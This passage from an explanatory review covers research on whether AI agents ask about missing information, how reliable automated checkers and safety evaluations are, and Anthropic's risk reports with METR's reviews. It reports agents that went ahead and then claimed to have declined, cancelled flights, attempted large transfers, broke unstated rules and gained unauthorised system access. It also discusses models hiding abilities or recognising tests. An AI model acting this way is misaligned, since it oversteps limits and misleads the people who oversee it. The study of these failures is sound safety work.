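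Noticing that information is missing and identifying what is missing also seem to be fairly separate abilities. Across models and problems, success at detecting a gap was only weakly correlated with success at choosing the question that would fill it (0.09 for logic and 0.11 for planning). When models could answer "not sure", GPT-4o did so on 0.7% of the planning problems and Claude on 4.6%, although 41.8% of those problems lacked a necessary fact.

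### Asking over several turns

QuestBench gives the model a list of questions to choose from, and one reply is enough to solve the problem. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write up to 25 questions of their own and learn from each reply. In the detective cases, the model questions five suspects to find a murderer. In the situation puzzles, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event, such as a letter that arrives after its writer's funeral. In the number game, it tries to guess a four-digit number and learns after each guess how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place.

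| | Murderer identified | Situation puzzles (F1) | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 43 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 55 | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | 57% | 49 | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 41 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 63 | 35% |
| Undergraduates | 80% | 67 | 100% |

The F1 score measures how closely the model's explanation matches the wording of the true one. The undergraduates' results come from a small demonstration, so their narrow lead on the situation puzzles means little. But their lead in the number game is very large.

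Models often asked suspects vague questions, such as whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the situation puzzles, the models asked about facts already given in the puzzle. In the number game, they often repeated guesses containing digits they could have ruled out. A question has no value under the value-of-information rule if the model can already work out the reply.

Progress also slowed as the models asked more questions. Their scores for uncovering relevant information rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points between the fifth and tenth questions, but by only 2.5 points between the twentieth and twenty-fifth. Allowing 100 guesses instead of 25 raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate in the number game only from 8% to 18%. A program that always guessed a number consistent with the earlier replies would need far fewer than 25 guesses.

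Some of these failures came from misunderstanding replies, which Zhou and colleagues found in 61% of GPT-4o's failed number games. They also gave several models the guesses and replies from Llama 3.1 405B's games and asked each for the number. GPT-4o found it 13% of the time, compared with 35% when it made its own guesses, so the choice of guesses mattered too.

### Coding agents that have to ask

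Newer models have the same trouble in practical work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a detail only when asked about it. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Hidden details obtained | Questions on target |
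|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Software** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
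| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The agents missed most of the hidden details in software tasks and asked many unhelpful questions. Almost three-quarters of Claude's questions about software were off target. This figure may be slightly unfair, because the simulated colleague rejected any question that was not about a hidden detail, even one a real colleague would have found sensible. The pass rates are also harsh, since an agent had to obtain every detail to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of obtaining each of four details would get all four in only 13% of attempts.

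An agent can't always ask everything at the start. In database tasks, Claude obtained 61% of the hidden details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. Models also didn't always ask when they noticed a problem. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, its reasoning showed that it knew it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway. Models in the missing-premise tests likewise suspected a gap but carried on.

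### Missing goals, context and rules

The kind of missing information makes a large difference. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks. They ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

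| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both | Estimated gain from replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Rules, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule in every task they finished. Replies would have helped little because the agents hardly ever asked questions, doing so in only about one run in 25, judging by the estimated gain. Whether breaking an unstated rule is the agent's fault is debatable, but an agent could ask for permission before opening protected data. To do that, it has to consider that a rule might exist, just as a doctor has to think of penicillin before noticing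 that it is missing from the record. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permissions and limits before anything else.

Across all incomplete and ambiguous instructions, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did.

### When to ask during a long task

The value of a reply can fall quickly once an agent has started work. Gulati and colleagues measured this by giving agents the missing information at set points, whether or not they had asked. The tasks came from Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, who made 285 incomplete versions of existing agent tasks. For one set of tasks that use online tools, the table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

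| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing, such as the data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A reply about the goal helped almost as much at the 10% point as at the start, but did not help at all by the 70% point. Replies about inputs lost their value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some inputs themselves. Each group had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

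In a separate test on office tasks, agents could decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is much too late when the missing information is the goal. Every task had something missing, so asking in about half of the sessions is weak evidence for Gulati and colleagues' description of GPT-5.2 as an "over-clarifier", although agents could complete some of the tasks without the missing information.

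### Training models to ask

Training can teach a model to ask fewer, more useful questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask about information missing from bug reports. They first removed different kinds of information from the reports, which lowered a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to do the most harm. The researchers also looked at which questions a user could answer. Someone who reports a bug can probably say which web address appears in the error message, but not what the internal state of the cache manager is.

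The training rewarded questions that were both useful and answerable. The coding agent fixed 36.8% of the faults with the trained model's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's. The trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 seems to have asked more than it needed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that extra questions often stopped helping or made results worse, because some replies added irrelevant material. GPT-5 also played the user and had the complete report, so real users might find the questions harder to answer.

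Trinh and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a hidden detail and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Counting only these points, a question pays if its chance of being on target is above p, where:

0.3 × p = 0.1 × (1 − p), so p = 0.25

An additional reward for the share of details obtained makes asking worthwhile at even lower odds. After training, the model obtained more of the details, asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training only on software tasks improved its questions about databases, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. The test used only 30 tasks of each kind.

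Other training has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that had uncovered useful information. The model's success rate in the detective cases rose from 31% to 62%, but its score on the situation puzzles fell from 43 to 39, and it still never found the number.

Training can also teach a model to stop asking too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares training methods on conversations in which a model must work out what a speaker is referring to. In one run with GRPO, a common method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

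Trained models may also ask too often. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to weigh the value of its questions asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Its decision on whether to ask was right for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Because its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, the agent must have asked unnecessary questions about at least 16% of the complete ones.

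## Relying on a model that reports nothing wrong

When an agent finishes a job without asking a question, the person who delegated the work often can't tell whether it had everything it needed or missed a gap. Similarly, when an automated checker passes a clinical note, the doctor who signs it has to decide how much to rely on the lack of a warning. That depends on how likely the checker was to give a warning if the note had a fault.

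### What a clean report is worth

Let p be the share of notes with a fault, d the checker's detection rate (the share of faulty notes that it flags) and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that a note has a fault although the checker passed it is:

P(fault | no flag) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is the earlier coverage formula with the detection rate in place of coverage and an allowance for false alarms.

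The research on AI-written clinical notes provides some numbers to try. The census of commercial scribes found a fault in 31.3% of notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the single-call checker flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean ones, and the pipeline flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. For every 1,000 notes, these rates would give:

| | Single call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
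| Faulty notes flagged | 115 | 77 |
| Faulty notes passed | 198 | 236 |
| Sound notes flagged | 43 | 19 |
| Sound notes passed | 644 | 668 |
| Chance of a fault if flagged | 73% | 81% |
| Chance of a fault if passed | 23% | 26% |

Without a checker, a doctor would face a 31% chance of a fault in a note, so a pass from either checker offers little reassurance. A flag is much more informative. To reduce the chance of a fault in a passed note to 5%, a checker with a false-alarm rate similar to theirs would need to detect about 89% of faulty notes.

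The 23% and 26% illustrate the calculation and don't describe any real product, because they combine figures from different samples and different types of error. The 31.3% covers every kind of fault in real notes, including wrong doses and invented findings, while the detection rates are for omissions that researchers planted in constructed notes. The benchmark's thresholds also did not transfer to real notes, where both methods flagged a far larger share of the notes with no known error than they had on the benchmark.

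A weak checker can look good when faults are rare. If only 5% of notes had a fault, about 97% of the notes that the single call passed would be sound, compared with 95% of all notes, yet the call would miss almost two-thirds of the faults. Someone choosing a checker should therefore ask what share of faults it detects, as well as how often the notes it passes are sound.

### Agents that should have stopped

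Agents that carry out tasks can also fail to warn the user, who may find out only after the agent has done something irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July, tests whether agents recognise when not to act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should go ahead. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools gives it a reason to stop, and it should refuse or ask for clarification.

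One task asks an agent to confirm that a draft policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's data lists the year as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025.

The main score, paired accuracy, gives credit only when the agent handles both versions correctly, like the paired score in CROWN-QA. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action and an LLM judge evaluates the agent's final message, and their results must match. When the task is only to provide information, the score depends on the judge alone.

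Liu and colleagues tested 17 models across four harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Agents were correct on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Paired accuracy is a harsh measure, since these two rates would give a score of only about 48% if the two abilities were unrelated.

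Five of the benchmark's eight categories involve missing or unreliable information, or tools that can't supply it:

| Reason to stop | Average paired accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction lacks a necessary detail | 51% | 69% |
| The instruction could mean more than one action | 39% | 53% |
| Sources contradict each other | 28% | 40% |
| No available tool can do the job | 67% | 97% |
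| A necessary tool fails | 56% | 76% |

Liu and colleagues classify the first three as gaps in information, and these were clearly harder than the two problems with tools. A failed tool can return an error message, but a detail the user left out gives the agent nothing to read. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents can read contradictory sources, and those were the hardest of all. In the categories where agents could discover the problem only while working, 74% of the failures came after the problem had appeared in a tool result.

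For the person who delegated the task, it matters what the agent did and also what its final message said. When agents should have stopped, their runs ended like this:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and explained | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but gave no refusal or question | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead and gave no refusal or question | 19.7% |
| The agent went ahead and then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

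In the second and third rows, which total 37.5% of runs, the user received no clear warning. If one task in ten contained a reason to stop, a task returned without a warning would have a 4% chance of containing such a reason, even if agents never gave false warnings.

The failure in the last row is the least common but the most dangerous, because the user believes that nothing happened. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the runs where it should have declined to make a change, and GPT-5.2 in about 9%. Other agents acted first and noticed the problem later. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller with no flight. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

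Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They declined correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information. Newer models were not consistently better at declining. Later Claude and Gemini models improved, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it while getting better at finishing tasks.

Models generated the tasks and environments, but three human reviewers each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. An agent fails if it takes the critical action, even if it states its doubts. Some users would be less strict, since stating an assumption and carrying on can be sensible when the user can easily undo the result.

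### Safety tests that find nothing

AI developers face the delegate's problem on a larger scale when they test a model for dangerous behaviour and find little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misalignment here means goals or tendencies that conflict with what the developer intended. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of the current models' training, and tests of their behaviour.

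Several arguments together are stronger than one only if they would fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each miss half of all problems will both miss a given problem 25% of the time. If they miss the same half, the second test adds nothing. Anthropic's first and last arguments could fail for the same reason. If its tests can't detect some kind of misalignment, they would also have missed it in earlier models, so those models' good record would be poor evidence that it is rare.

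Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might have hidden abilities, might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or might misbehave only in situations that testers are unlikely to create. Each would make a dangerous model more likely to produce a clean test result.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic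 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can consistently agree with the conclusion while doubting the methods. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned before testing, and that a safe model always passes. After a clean result, that chance falls to 0.5% if the tests detect 90% of dangerously misaligned models, but only to 4% if they detect 20%. A reviewer who doesn't know the detection rate can't learn much from the result and needs other reasons to think the risk is low.

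Limited ability is a good reason because it applies whether or not the model is misaligned. But it rests partly on tests that models failed, and a model hiding its abilities would fail them too. It will also weaken as models improve, so a developer can't simply carry the conclusion over to its next model.

METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might have behaved differently if it recognised the tests. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the related point, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell from published test scores whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks. A good score is not evidence of safety if a dangerous model would get the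 same score after such training.

Low risk also doesn't mean that warning systems are working. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR had much greater access to Anthropic's private data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

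### When a search misses part of its scope

Anthropic's search for security incidents missed something, and the miss is unusually well documented. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

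Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. No one could have detected this incident from the July count, because the scan had never examined those transcripts.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

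The wider search greatly improved coverage, but its detection rate remains uncertain. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test, since a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

Monitoring can also lapse for a time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous material) related to chemical and biological weapons. The lack of alerts during that gap is not evidence about any material the classifier failed to screen.

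### What a report of absence should disclose

METR's reviews show how disclosing the conditions of a review can make the absence of further criticism easier to interpret. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it, but that it made no redactions and their conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the text. They also explain that they worked only from the company's internal report and that their review was relatively light. Without those statements, a reader couldn't tell whether METR had no further criticisms, lacked the access to find them, or had been unable to publish them.

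An agent's report that it found nothing needs similar details. For the hospital agent that looks for a penicillin allergy, a useful report might contain:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent searched | The hospital's allergy list and all drug charts since 2015 |
| What it did not search | Paper notes from before 2015 |
| Which lookups failed | The primary-care database timed out twice |
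| What it changed | Nothing |
| Measured detection rate | The same search found 92 of 100 known allergies in a test |
| Measured false-alarm rate | It reported an allergy for 3 of 100 patients without one |

The doctor can now see that the next step is to contact the primary-care practice. The doctor can also better judge whether the 92% applies to this patient, which it does only if the test used the same sources and they all worked. If the test included the primary-care database, the true rate for this search is probably lower.

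Software should fill in the first four rows from a log of what the agent did. GroundEval showed that an agent's own account can convince LLM judges even when the agent never opened the relevant page. The status tags described earlier can distinguish a lookup that failed from one that found nothing. A log would also show when an agent sent the money but claimed to have declined.

Measuring the detection rate requires giving the agent cases with known answers, such as documents with planted faults. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. An agent that finds all 20 planted faults could still have a true detection rate of 86%, since at that rate it would find all 20 about 5% of the time. If it finds 100 out of 100, the equivalent rate is 97%. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, or the measured rate may not apply to real ones, as happened with the clinical notes.

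A checker's reliability needs to be measured separately for each important type of fault. In the clinical census, two of the three commercial scribes recorded a physical examination after a telephone consultation, where none could have taken place. A checker that looks only for omissions could correctly report none in such a note and still miss the invented examination.

### Whether the extra checks are worth the cost

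A clean report saves time only if it lets the delegate safely skip some other check. Suppose that a doctor can reread a note in three minutes and finds half of the faulty ones. By the value-of-information rule, rereading is worthwhile when:

cost of a missed fault > 3 minutes / [P(fault) × 0.5]

With no checker and a 31.3% chance of a fault, the doctor should reread the note if missing a fault would be worse than losing about 19 minutes. If the single-call checker in the first example passes the note, that threshold rises only to about 26 minutes. Many clinical faults would be far worse than that, so the doctor should still reread the note. With a checker good enough to reduce the chance of a fault to 5%, the threshold would be two hours, and the doctor could reasonably skip rereading notes where a fault would do little harm.

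A clinic that makes its checker more sensitive will miss fewer omissions but have to reread more notes. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes. At its original cut-off on real notes, the single call would flag about half of all notes, and each note it passed would have a 4.6% chance of containing an omission. At the stricter setting the researchers tried later, it would flag only about 9% of notes, but the chance for each note it passed would rise to 11.5%. These estimates are rough, partly because the census probably missed some omissions.

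Agents that decline tasks present the same choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost identical paired accuracy in AgentAbstain, but Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have stopped, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude. If one task in ten contains a reason to stop, Claude is the better choice only if failing to stop is more than about nine times as harmful as failing to complete a sound task. That may well be true of bank transfers but is unlikely for routine file searches. The calculation treats all failures to stop as equally harmful, although some of these agents did no harm and only failed to explain why they had halted.

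Users can avoid part of this trade-off by requiring approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. Of the 541 tools in AgentAbstain, 365 only look up or check information, so an agent could use them freely. A program could hold back calls to the other 176 until a person approves them or the agent has made the relevant checks. In the flight example, the agent would have to find a seat on the next departure before cancelling the existing booking.
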